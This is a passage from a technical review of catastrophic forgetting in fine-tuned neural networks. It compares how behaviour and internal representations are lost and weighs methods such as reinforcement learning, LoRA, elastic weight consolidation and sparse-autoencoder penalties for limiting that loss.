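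### Three measures of forgetting

During this fine-tuning, the researchers tracked three things:

1. *Use of deleted rules in the output.* They had the model write sequences, worked out the tree behind each one, and counted how often it used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, the rate was about one half.
2. *Similarity of representations.* They took a sequence made with kept rules and replaced one pair with a deleted synonym. They then compared the model's activations for the two versions.
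3. *Prediction from context.* They gave the model sequences with deleted rules in the earlier part but a last token that followed the kept rules. To predict that token well, the model has to interpret the deleted rules correctly.

The similarity measure is

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)^\top \hat h(x')\right]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two versions of the sequence, $\hat h$ is the final activation with each of its $d = 512$ entries standardised, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many sequences. A value near 1 means that the model treats the deleted pair and its synonym alike. For comparison, the researchers also measured $q$ after replacing a symbol with a different one.

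They checked the second measure with a linear probe that reads the hidden symbol from the activations. They trained a new probe after every layer at each checkpoint and reported the best one, so a concept that had only moved to another layer would not count as lost. However, they trained the probes only on sequences with kept rules and tested them on sequences with deleted rules. A low score therefore shows that the model no longer represents deleted rules in the same way as their synonyms, but a probe trained on the deleted rules might still read the hidden symbol. The third measure helps because it tests whether the model itself can still use the information.

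### The output changes first

The model's use of deleted rules fell from one half to almost zero at every level, starting with the lowest, but the similarity $q$ stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. Predictions from contexts with deleted rules improved at first, as the model learned which continuations to expect, and then stayed near the best possible level. They got worse only when $q$ began to fall.

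Prompting did not bring the old output back, even while the representation was intact. When given the first half of a sequence with some deleted rules in it, the model wrote a second half that used almost only kept rules but still fitted the first. Much later in fine-tuning, the second half often no longer fitted, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

#### Why some rules disappear sooner

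The speed of suppression depends on how much the new data change the next token's probabilities. At the lowest level, a token originally has about six possible successors, each with a probability of 1/6. In the fine-tuning data, three have a probability of 1/3 and three have zero, so every probability must change by 1/6. A rule higher in the tree affects the next token only through further random choices, which partly average out, so deleting that rule changes the next token's probabilities less.

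Luo and colleagues estimate the typical change for a rule at level $\ell$ as

$$\delta_\ell \approx \frac{\sqrt{1 - (k/m)^\ell}}{\sqrt{v}\; k^{\ell/2}}$$

where $v = 24$ is the number of symbols, $m = 6$ the original number of rules per symbol, and $k = 3$ the number kept. The main effect comes from $k^{\ell/2}$, which grows by a factor of about 1.7 with each level. If a weaker signal takes proportionally longer to learn, the rules at the top of the tree should take about five times as long to disappear as those at the bottom. The measured curves agree with this.

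The agreement is better than the theory justifies. The derivation treats the model as a linear readout from fixed features, but a linearised copy of the transformer matched the real one only at the lowest level and was slower at the others. The researchers leave this as an open problem. The loss of the representations showed no such order and began at about the same time at all three levels measured.

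### Slow loss through accumulated noise

The different timing suggests a different cause. Luo and colleagues propose that, on average, the training gradient neither damages nor protects the representation of the deleted rules. But each update is noisy because it is computed from a random batch of sequences. Over many steps, this noise makes the weights drift, and the representation eventually deteriorates because nothing in the new data corrects the drift.

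The researchers used Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If a weight always moves in the same direction, it moves $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the direction is random, most steps cancel out and the typical distance is $\eta\sqrt{t}$. After 10,000 steps, these distances are $10{,}000\,\eta$ and $100\,\eta$.

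Suppose the output changes once the weights have moved steadily by a distance $a$, and the representation is lost once they have drifted by a distance $b$. The two times are then

$$t_{\text{output}} = \frac{a}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representation}} = \left(\frac{b}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the time suppression takes and quadruples the time the loss of the representation takes. For example, if suppression took 1,000 steps and the loss took a million, they would now take 2,000 and four million.

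A lower learning rate therefore protects the representation even if training continues until the output has changed by the same amount. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed, and the drift becomes $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\sqrt{2t} \approx 0.71\,\eta\sqrt{t}$, or 29% less than before.

#### Tests of the explanation

Luo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The three curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when plotted against $\eta t$, and the curves for $q$ and the linear probe coincided when plotted against $\eta^2 t$, as the formulas predict. Late in training, the weights' distance from their original values also grew roughly as $\sqrt{t}$.

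The slow deterioration of the representation could still have been a delayed effect of suppression, because the ordinary training loss keeps pushing down the probability of deleted rules even after the model has almost stopped using them. The researchers therefore changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose logit (its score before conversion to a probability) was at least 8 below the highest one. A gap of 8 makes a token about 3,000 times less likely than the top one. With this change, the model's use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representation deteriorated on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

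They also pulled the weights back towards their original values $\theta_0$ at every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. The model still stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly, so suppression requires only a small change in the weights. But the drift stopped growing, and with a strong enough pull the probe stayed close to perfect for the whole run.

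Weight decay, a standard setting in language-model training, had the opposite effect. It shrinks the weights slightly at every step, $\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta$, and so moves them away from their original values over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or 100,000 steps with $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The representation was lost sooner when this took less time than the noise would have needed to erase it.

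Together, these tests are good evidence that drift causes the slow loss in this grammar. Changing the drift directly changed when the representation was lost without affecting suppression, which makes the evidence stronger than the curves for different learning rates alone.

#### Relearning the deleted rules

If a representation survives, a model should relearn the old behaviour quickly. Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from different stages of fine-tuning, trained them on the full grammar again, and measured how long each level took to recover. Between suppression and representational loss, the model relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new transformer learned them. After the representation was lost, only the top level was still faster to relearn, and the other three took longer than in a new transformer.

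But slow relearning doesn't prove that a representation is gone, even though fast relearning is evidence that it has survived. Relearning time began to rise while the probe was still nearly perfect, because longer fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less likely, and retraining had to undo this. Rules at the lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even when their representation was intact. These times come from a single run.

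### Two languages and code formatting

To see whether the same sequence occurs in ordinary text, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents that switched at random between English and French from one sentence to the next. They used machine translation to produce the missing version of each sentence. They then fine-tuned the model on English alone.

The model had almost stopped writing in French long before step 100. To track the representation, the researchers compared the activations at the end of a French sentence and at the end of the same sentence with its middle words shuffled. If the two become more similar, the model is encoding less of what depends on word order. The similarity rose quickly only after about 100 steps. Around the same time, the model began to get worse at predicting an English sentence from the French text before it.

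Two further tests suggest that this was a real loss:

- The researchers had the model predict an English sentence after either the relevant French text or unrelated French sentences. Before the turning point, relevant French text helped the model as much as relevant English text did. By the end, the French text helped little more than it did in a model that had never been trained on French.
- They retrained the model on both languages. From step 100, it recovered its French almost at once. From step 1,000 onwards, it needed nearly as much training as a model that had learned only English, although both still learned French faster than a new transformer did.

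The results were similar when the researchers kept French and removed English, when they used Turkish instead of French, and when they used no weight decay. But each of these comparisons used a single fine-tuning run, and all the tests showing that drift is the cause used the artificial grammar.

The gap between the two kinds of forgetting was also much smaller in absolute terms. In the grammar, the representations lasted orders of magnitude longer than the behaviour. Here the turning point came after only about 3.3 million tokens of English, 0.1% of the text used in the first training. A developer therefore can't assume that a representation will survive just because it is lost more slowly than the behaviour.

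The evidence from larger models is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files with uniform formatting. In one experiment they converted all indentation to four spaces, and in another they converted two older ways of inserting values into text to the newer *f-string* format. They then tracked the styles that no longer appeared. They found a similar separation only "in limited cases", which does not support their conclusion that it is general in natural language. Formatting may also be a poor test, since a model can stop using tabs without losing any concept it needs for writing code.

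### Facts that collapse within a few hundred steps

Other experiments seem to show much faster forgetting. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on invented biographies of 64,000 people, much like those in Zheng and colleagues' study of spurious forgetting. They then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people.

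The model's ability to predict the attributes of the original 64,000 people collapsed within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, before it had learned much about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. This was partly because the model had already been making confident but wrong predictions about people it had never read about. Correcting this overconfidence early in fine-tuning also damaged its recall of the original facts.

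Mixing biographies of the original people into the new data, a method called *replay*, reduced the final loss and helped the model recover old facts, but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people who appeared rarely in the original data caused no such drop and raised accuracy on those people from about 50% to nearly 70%, so the damage came from adding new people rather than from further training itself.

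#### Evidence for interference in the feed-forward layers

Zucchet and colleagues considered two places where the damage might occur, the attention heads and the MLP blocks (also called feed-forward layers). The attention patterns they measured hardly changed during fine-tuning, which suggests that the heads could still find the person's name when the model had to predict an attribute. The MLP blocks work like a memory that returns an attribute when given a name.

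The researchers tested this with a small network that had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and no attention. It learned to match 8,192 random vectors, representing names, to 30 possible answers, and then learned some new pairs. It forgot the old pairs much as the transformer had forgotten old facts, and replay again helped only partly. This shows that forgetting of this kind doesn't require attention, but it doesn't prove that the feed-forward layers cause it in the transformer. The researchers could test that by restoring only those layers to their original weights.

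A simplified memory shows how new facts can interfere with old ones. Suppose it stores each fact by adding the product of a value vector $v_i$ and a name vector $k_i$ to a matrix, and returns $v_1$ cleanly when given $k_1$. After $n$ new facts are added, it returns

$$v_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} (k_j^\top k_1)\, v_j$$

where the sum covers the new facts. If the names are random vectors of length one in 64 dimensions, as in the small network, a typical overlap $k_j^\top k_1$ is about 1/8. If the values also have length one, the unwanted part has a length of roughly $\sqrt{n}/8$. It is half as long as the correct answer after 16 new facts, and equally long after 64. The memory gives worse answers even though the old fact, $v_1$, is still in the sum.

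#### Does this contradict the slow account?

Zucchet and colleagues measured the model's predictions, which change quickly in both studies, so the collapse alone does not show that the representation was lost. They conclude that early fine-tuning erases much of the old knowledge, but they did not train new probes for the old facts or test how easily the model could recover them. Some accuracy remained even when the loss had risen to about the level of a model that knew nothing about individuals. In some runs, predictions about the original people later improved without any replay. Their attributes were random, so the model could not have worked them out from the new biographies. At least some of the old facts must therefore have survived.

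After a similar collapse in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment, retraining on half of the old questions restored nearly all the answers to the other half. Their fine-tuning used a much lower learning rate relative to the first training, so the same recovery might not happen here.

Luo and colleagues removed some rules and added nothing, so the gradient did not push the weights that represented those rules toward a new use. New biographies, however, have to be stored in the same memory as the old ones, so the gradient consistently pushes to change weights that the old facts depend on, which can damage those facts without noise building up first.

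A smaller experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests the same. When they replaced all the rules at one level with new ones instead of deleting some, the model's predictions soon became about as poor as if it had learned only the levels below. Relearning then took much longer than this first adjustment. The researchers caution that their measurements do not show whether the old rules had been completely lost.

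The findings are compatible but concern different kinds of content. The account of slow forgetting applies best to general structure that the new data neither use nor replace. It does not imply that individual facts will remain usable for long when a model has to store many similar new ones. Researchers could check whether Zucchet and colleagues' model had lost its facts by applying Zheng and colleagues' retraining test after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

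### Which layers change most

Researchers studied where forgetting happens in image classifiers before they studied it in large language models. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three types of image classifier on five classes of small photographs and then on five other classes. As measured by CKA, the lower layers changed little during the second task, while the layers near the output changed a lot.

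CKA can't show whether such changes cause forgetting, so after training on the second task, the researchers also reset the top layers to their weights from the end of the first task, leaving the layers below unchanged. Accuracy on the first task rose substantially, and by more than when they reset the same number of bottom layers. The lower layers were therefore still producing activations that the old top layers could use.

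Two common methods for reducing forgetting, including replay, worked mainly by keeping the top layers stable. But another method allows large changes in those layers without forgetting, so a layer can change a great deal and still work for the old task.

#### Overlap between tasks

Ramasesh and colleagues also explained why some tasks interfere more than others. In their simplified model, the second task changes only the weights of the last layer. If $g(x)$ is the activation just before that layer, one training step changes the network's output for an old input $x$ by

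$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \left(g(x)^\top g(x')\right) \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where the sum covers the new inputs $x'$ and $L$ is the loss on the new task. If the old and new activations are at right angles, every product is zero and the output for the old input stays the same. If the two tasks are identical, the outputs change, but only because the network is getting more practice. The worst forgetting should occur between these extremes, when the inputs look similar to the network but require different answers.

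An experiment confirmed this. The researchers blended the images and labels of the first task with those of a dissimilar second task in varying proportions, and forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends. The formula gives a precise form to French's 1991 explanation that forgetting comes from overlapping activations. But it assumes that the activations do not change, so it covers only cases where the network loses its readout while the representation stays intact.

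#### Large language models

The same layers may not matter in large language models. In Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment, freezing the lowest layers preserved many of the old answers, so changes near the input must have contributed to the forgetting.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the final layers as "highly plastic" and recommends training the middle ones instead. The authors fine-tuned OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and measured its *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well:

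| Layers trained | Perplexity on IFEval | Perplexity on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All, with LoRA | 14.70 | 13.76 |
| Last layers only | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| Middle layers only | 14.54 | 13.60 |

Training the middle layers kept perplexity closest to the original model's, but the values differ by only about 1%. IFEval and MT-Bench also test how well a model follows instructions, so perplexity on their texts is weak evidence of whether the model has kept its knowledge from pretraining.

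*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Imanov, 2026) has too many inconsistencies to serve as evidence. It reports that fine-tuning six very large models on a series of tasks disrupted attention heads mainly in the lower layers, while CKA fell most in the middle layers, by 0.32 to 0.47. These findings would conflict with the results from image classifiers.

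Imanov says he fine-tuned three of the six models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, through their developers' commercial services. Such services don't normally let customers freeze chosen layers or inspect gradients, yet he reports the effect of freezing attention layers "across all model scales". He says the experiments included models of up to 1.5 trillion parameters, but later says they did not reach one trillion. He also says every dataset had at least 50,000 training examples, but HumanEval, a programming test he lists among them, has only 164 problems.

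The paper's results are also inconsistent. Forgetting was worst for the least similar tasks, but the paper also reports a strong correlation (0.87) in the opposite direction. It describes a fall in accuracy from 89.3% to 67.2% as an absolute loss of 24.8%, but the difference is 22.1 percentage points. The stated total of 35,000 GPU-hours could be correct, but the design implies roughly 900 fine-tuning runs for the three open models, which leaves only about 39 GPU-hours per run for both training and analysis.

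Researchers could better locate forgetting by repeating the reset experiment on an open language model, restoring the original weights of one block of layers at a time and measuring which old abilities return. They could then train new probes on the same layers to see whether fine-tuning had destroyed the information or only changed how the model used it.

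## Training choices that decide how much is lost

Developers would rather prevent forgetting than locate it afterwards. Besides replay, lower learning rates and frozen layers, they can choose among methods that limit different things:

| Choice | What it limits | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning | How far the outputs move on the new task | Mostly behaviour, some weights |
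| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | The rank of the change to each weight matrix | Weights and behaviour |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Movement of weights that matter for an old task | Mostly behaviour |
| A penalty on SAE features | Which features can become active | Features and behaviour |

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Both methods used the same prompts, and the reward in reinforcement learning depended only on whether the answer was right. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on six tests of older abilities.

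Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task while hardly changing scores on earlier tasks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on those tasks, the largest in mathematics.

#### Measuring the distance between outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues tie this difference to the *KL divergence* between the original model's output probabilities $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model's $\pi$. For a prompt $x$ it is

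$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where the sum covers all possible answers $y$. Suppose a prompt has two acceptable answers, "4" and "four", and the original model writes "4" 80% of the time. If a fine-tuned model writes each half the time, the divergence is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

If the model writes "four" 90% of the time, the divergence is 1.36. All three models are always right, so they have the same accuracy. But supervised fine-tuning on texts that always spell out numbers would push the model towards the larger divergence, while a reward for correctness would not.

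To test the idea, the researchers trained a small network to recognise pictures of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different solutions were perfect. A curve fitted to the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. In the language models it explained 71%.

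The researchers also ran an intervention on the small network, which gives stronger evidence than these correlations. They calculated the labels that give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Forgetting therefore depends more on which answers the model learns from than on which algorithm the developer uses.

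#### Learning from the model's own answers

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it has just written (*on-policy* data) and teaches it to avoid wrong ones. Either difference could explain the result, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested each separately on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used both right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which compared the methods across several tasks and model families, also credits on-policy data.

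An example shows why such data keep a model close to its starting point. Suppose the model writes "4" 40% of the time, "four" 10% and a wrong answer 50%. If training keeps only the right answers in their existing proportions, the model ends up writing "4" 80% of the time and "four" 20%. Among solutions that are always right, this one has the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_0)$, which is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Always writing "four" would give $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

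Shenfeld and colleagues prove this argument in general form, but it uses the divergence in the opposite direction from their forgetting law, so the proof does not directly explain the law. In the example, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi)$ is infinite because the new model never gives an answer that the original gave half the time. In the small network, both directions predicted forgetting well, explaining 93% and 96% of the variation.

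The evidence is also mainly about behaviour. How much the activations changed explained only 52 to 55% of the variation in the small network, and the researchers trained no new probes for the old abilities. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly prevent diminishment rather than the loss of representations.

#### Replications and counterexamples

Later work supports the advantage of on-policy data more firmly than it supports the law. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the law on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on a biomedical dataset. Each correlation is based on only six fine-tuned models, so neither is precise.

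In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, the model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than the supervised one despite a larger KL divergence from the original model. This does not contradict the law, because the researchers measured divergence on the old tasks and the law concerns divergence on the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so they compared supervised training alone with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, rather than with reinforcement learning alone.

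The theoretical paper *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning barely disturbs old behaviour if the old and new outputs overlap little. This result assumes a training target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, but ordinary rewards for a new task don't guarantee such a target.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the clearest challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting. They argue that earlier studies used test data released years before the model, which may have appeared in its pretraining data, making it easier to retain. They mainly measure forgetting by accuracy on tasks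 learned earlier in the sequence, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tested broad abilities from before fine-tuning. The results may differ because recently learned skills are more fragile.

They also dispute where to measure the divergence. If $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on the *old* task, from the model before the new training to the model after it, they prove that

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}}$$

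where $B$ is the range of possible rewards and $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens. With rewards of 0 or 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and $D_{\text{old}} = 0.0001$, accuracy can fall by at most 10 points. No such limit follows from the divergence on the new task unless the two tasks are similar. The two accounts are compatible if new-task divergence is a useful proxy in some settings and a poor one in others, which would also fit the mixed correlations above.

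#### The cost of staying close

Reinforcement learning is slower than supervised fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, it adapted more slowly to the science questions and sometimes left the new task only partly learned. Reinforcement learning also depends on the model sometimes finding a good answer, so it is a poor way to teach facts the model has never read. If the right answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the model writes 64 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is about 0.6%.

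Developers can instead add a penalty on KL divergence, but the results vary. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that the usual penalty, measured on the new task, did not reduce forgetting in their sequence of tasks and made new tasks harder to learn. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports better results with supervised LoRA training. A strong penalty nearly eliminated forgetting but weakened learning, while a weak one allowed full learning with considerable forgetting. Combining the weak penalty with replay cut forgetting more than sevenfold without impairing learning of the new task.

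### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Reinforcement learning might also preserve old abilities by leaving most of the network's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning, in which they include preference methods such as DPO, had changed roughly 5 to 30% of the weights, compared with 85 to 94% for supervised fine-tuning.

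The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers, and the updates had almost full rank, unlike LoRA updates. When the researchers repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen, the resulting models were nearly identical to those from the original runs and scored slightly higher on average. The number of weights that changed also depended on the training data. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged.

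Much of this sparsity is a rounding effect. These models store weights in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format that can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. A typical reinforcement learning step is about 0.000003, so the weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision instead, the updates were no longer sparse and performance stayed the same.

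The measured fraction of changed weights also depends on how researchers count changes. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.001 are 0.0000076 apart, so this rule misses real changes to small weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight. On a partly different set of models, they found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 19% unchanged. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but it can change far more than 30% of them.

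Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. In one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they compared which weights changed in five training runs that used different data and algorithms. Of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs, 55 to 60% changed in both, compared with 37 to 47% expected by chance. Visible updates therefore tend to occur in certain parts of a given model, though the effect is moderate.

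These results don't show that sparse updates protect concepts. A large change to a few weights can destroy a concept that depends on them, while a small change to every weight can be harmless. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, measures of weight change explained at most 58% of the variation in forgetting. The number of changed weights results from how gently the model was trained, and counting them is a poor substitute for measuring what the model still represents.

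### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA restricts each update to a low rank, which seems likely to protect the original model. Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, but also learned less. It might have forgotten less only because it learned less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) ruled this out for RoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, by showing that LoRA still forgot less when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new tasks.

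They then found that LoRA changes the weights in a characteristic way. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

where each term takes the part of the input along $v_i$ and writes it along $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The terms with the largest $\sigma_i$ have the most influence.

#### Finding intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed each matrix before and after fine-tuning. They took the ten strongest directions in the fine-tuned matrix and compared each one with all the original directions. A direction is an *intruder dimension* if its highest cosine similarity with any of them is below a chosen threshold:

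$$\max_i \cos(u'_j, u_i) < \epsilon$$

A direction that training has only adjusted might still have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its old version. An intruder mixes many old directions and is not similar to any of them. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, an even mixture of all the original directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

Models trained with LoRA had many intruders, including Llama 2 7B models trained on code or mathematics with ranks as high as 256. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest directions. The mathematics model trained with LoRA at rank 2,048 also had none among its ten strongest.

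#### Scaling them down

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

$$W_\lambda = W' + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma u v^\top$$

Here $W'$ is the fine-tuned matrix. Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves it unchanged, and $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, $\lambda = 0.3$ removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model that had learned to recognise duplicate questions, $\lambda = 0.7$ also removed a third of the forgetting, with no loss of accuracy.

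In a comparison test, weakening an original direction of similar strength increased forgetting. The comparison is uneven because weakening an intruder undoes part of fine-tuning and moves the matrix back towards the original, while weakening an original direction moves it further away. Shrinking another part of the LoRA update by the same amount would be a fairer control. Even so, the result shows that much of the forgetting comes from a component the new task hardly needs at full strength.

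LoRA's advantage also depends on its settings. At high learning rates, RoBERTa models trained with LoRA developed more intruder dimensions and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, the LoRA models lost their old abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and those with the lowest ranks did worst. The researchers retrained the classifier for each task before testing it, so an outdated classifier can't explain the loss. Of their experiments, this one comes closest to testing concepts.

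On a single task, LoRA learns difficult material such as code less well than full fine-tuning does. The gap may be smaller in reinforcement learning, for which Zhu and colleagues cite a report that even rank-1 LoRA can match full fine-tuning.

### Protecting the weights that matter

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets every weight change but makes some changes expensive. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

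$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \theta^*_k)^2$$

where $\theta^*_k$ is the value of weight $k$ after the old task. $F_k$, an entry of the *Fisher information*, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the old task's answers with respect to that weight. It is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably alter those answers.

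Suppose two weights have $F$ values of 10 and 0.1, and $\lambda = 1$. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the penalty, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.0005, so training will change the second instead where it can. If every $F_k$ were the same, the penalty would pull all weights equally strongly towards their original values, like the one that preserved the representations in the artificial grammar.

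For small changes, EWC's penalty approximates the KL divergence on the old task, the quantity in the bound above. But it treats each weight separately. If the old output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves that output unchanged, yet EWC penalises this as much as raising both.

The main obstacle to using EWC in current language models is their size. EWC stores an importance value and an old value for every weight, which adds 28 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number. It also needs extra gradient computations on old data, and many developers who fine-tune an open model don't have that data. Luo, Wang and colleagues consider such methods difficult to use in large distributed training. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, even weight changes scaled by Fisher information predicted forgetting far less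 well than KL divergence did.

Luo, Wang and colleagues propose a related method that uses fewer resources, called Continual Policy Optimization. It treats the weights that moved furthest during one task as the important ones and penalises moving them during the next. They report that models of three sizes forgot less and still learned the new tasks well. However, the distance a weight moves is only a rough guide to its importance. The method also protects no weights during the first task, so the penalty does not preserve the original model's abilities at that stage.

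With any such penalty, a larger $\lambda$ preserves more of what the model already learned but makes it less able to learn the new task. This conflict is worst when both tasks depend on the same weights.

### Protecting the features

Penalties on weights or outputs don't refer to concepts. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tried to protect concepts directly. Their method, SAE-FT, starts by training an SAE on the final image vectors of the original CLIP and freezing it. During fine-tuning, each picture goes through both the original and the changing image encoder, which gives activations $h$ and $h'$ and feature lists $f$ and $f'$. The method adds two penalties to the classification loss:

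$$\lambda_1\left\|(h' - h) - W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f)\right\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,f_k = 0} |f'_k|$$

The first part penalises any change that the SAE's features can't describe. The second penalises activity in any of the $p$ features that were inactive for this picture in the original model. The SAE always keeps a fixed number of features active, so a new feature can enter only by displacing an old one. Penalising new features therefore also discourages the loss of old ones, but the strengths of existing features can change freely. For a picture of a pirate ship that CLIP had mistaken for a schooner, the fine-tuned model kept both the schooner and pirate-ship features and made the pirate-ship one stronger.

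Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and on four variants with altered or unusual pictures. They compared SAE-FT with WiSE-FT, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights, and with an L2 penalty on the squared change in activations, $\|h' - h\|^2$:

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average on four variants | Original features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% |
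| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 43% |
| L2 penalty on activations | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

SAE-FT kept far more features than weight averaging and somewhat more than the L2 penalty. It beat the L2 penalty by only 0.1 accuracy points on each measure, about as much as its own results varied between runs. Most of the benefit therefore comes from limiting how far the activations move, and the SAE adds control over which features change.

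The overlap figures need careful interpretation because the method uses the same SAE for training and scoring. A model that has learned to satisfy this SAE's dictionary will naturally score well on it. The 19% overlap for plain fine-tuning also doesn't show that 81% of the concepts were erased, as Morelli and colleagues suggest, because the old dictionary no longer fitted that model's activations at all.

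Accuracy on other datasets gives some evidence that SAE-FT also preserves usable abilities. With CLIP's original text-based classifier, average accuracy on four datasets not used for fine-tuning was 86.7% before fine-tuning, 83.1% after plain fine-tuning, and 87.8% after SAE-FT.

In these experiments, SAE-FT protected existing concepts and still learned ImageNet better than plain fine-tuning did. But CLIP already had features for most everyday objects. On a task that requires a visual concept CLIP lacks, both penalties would make that concept harder to learn.
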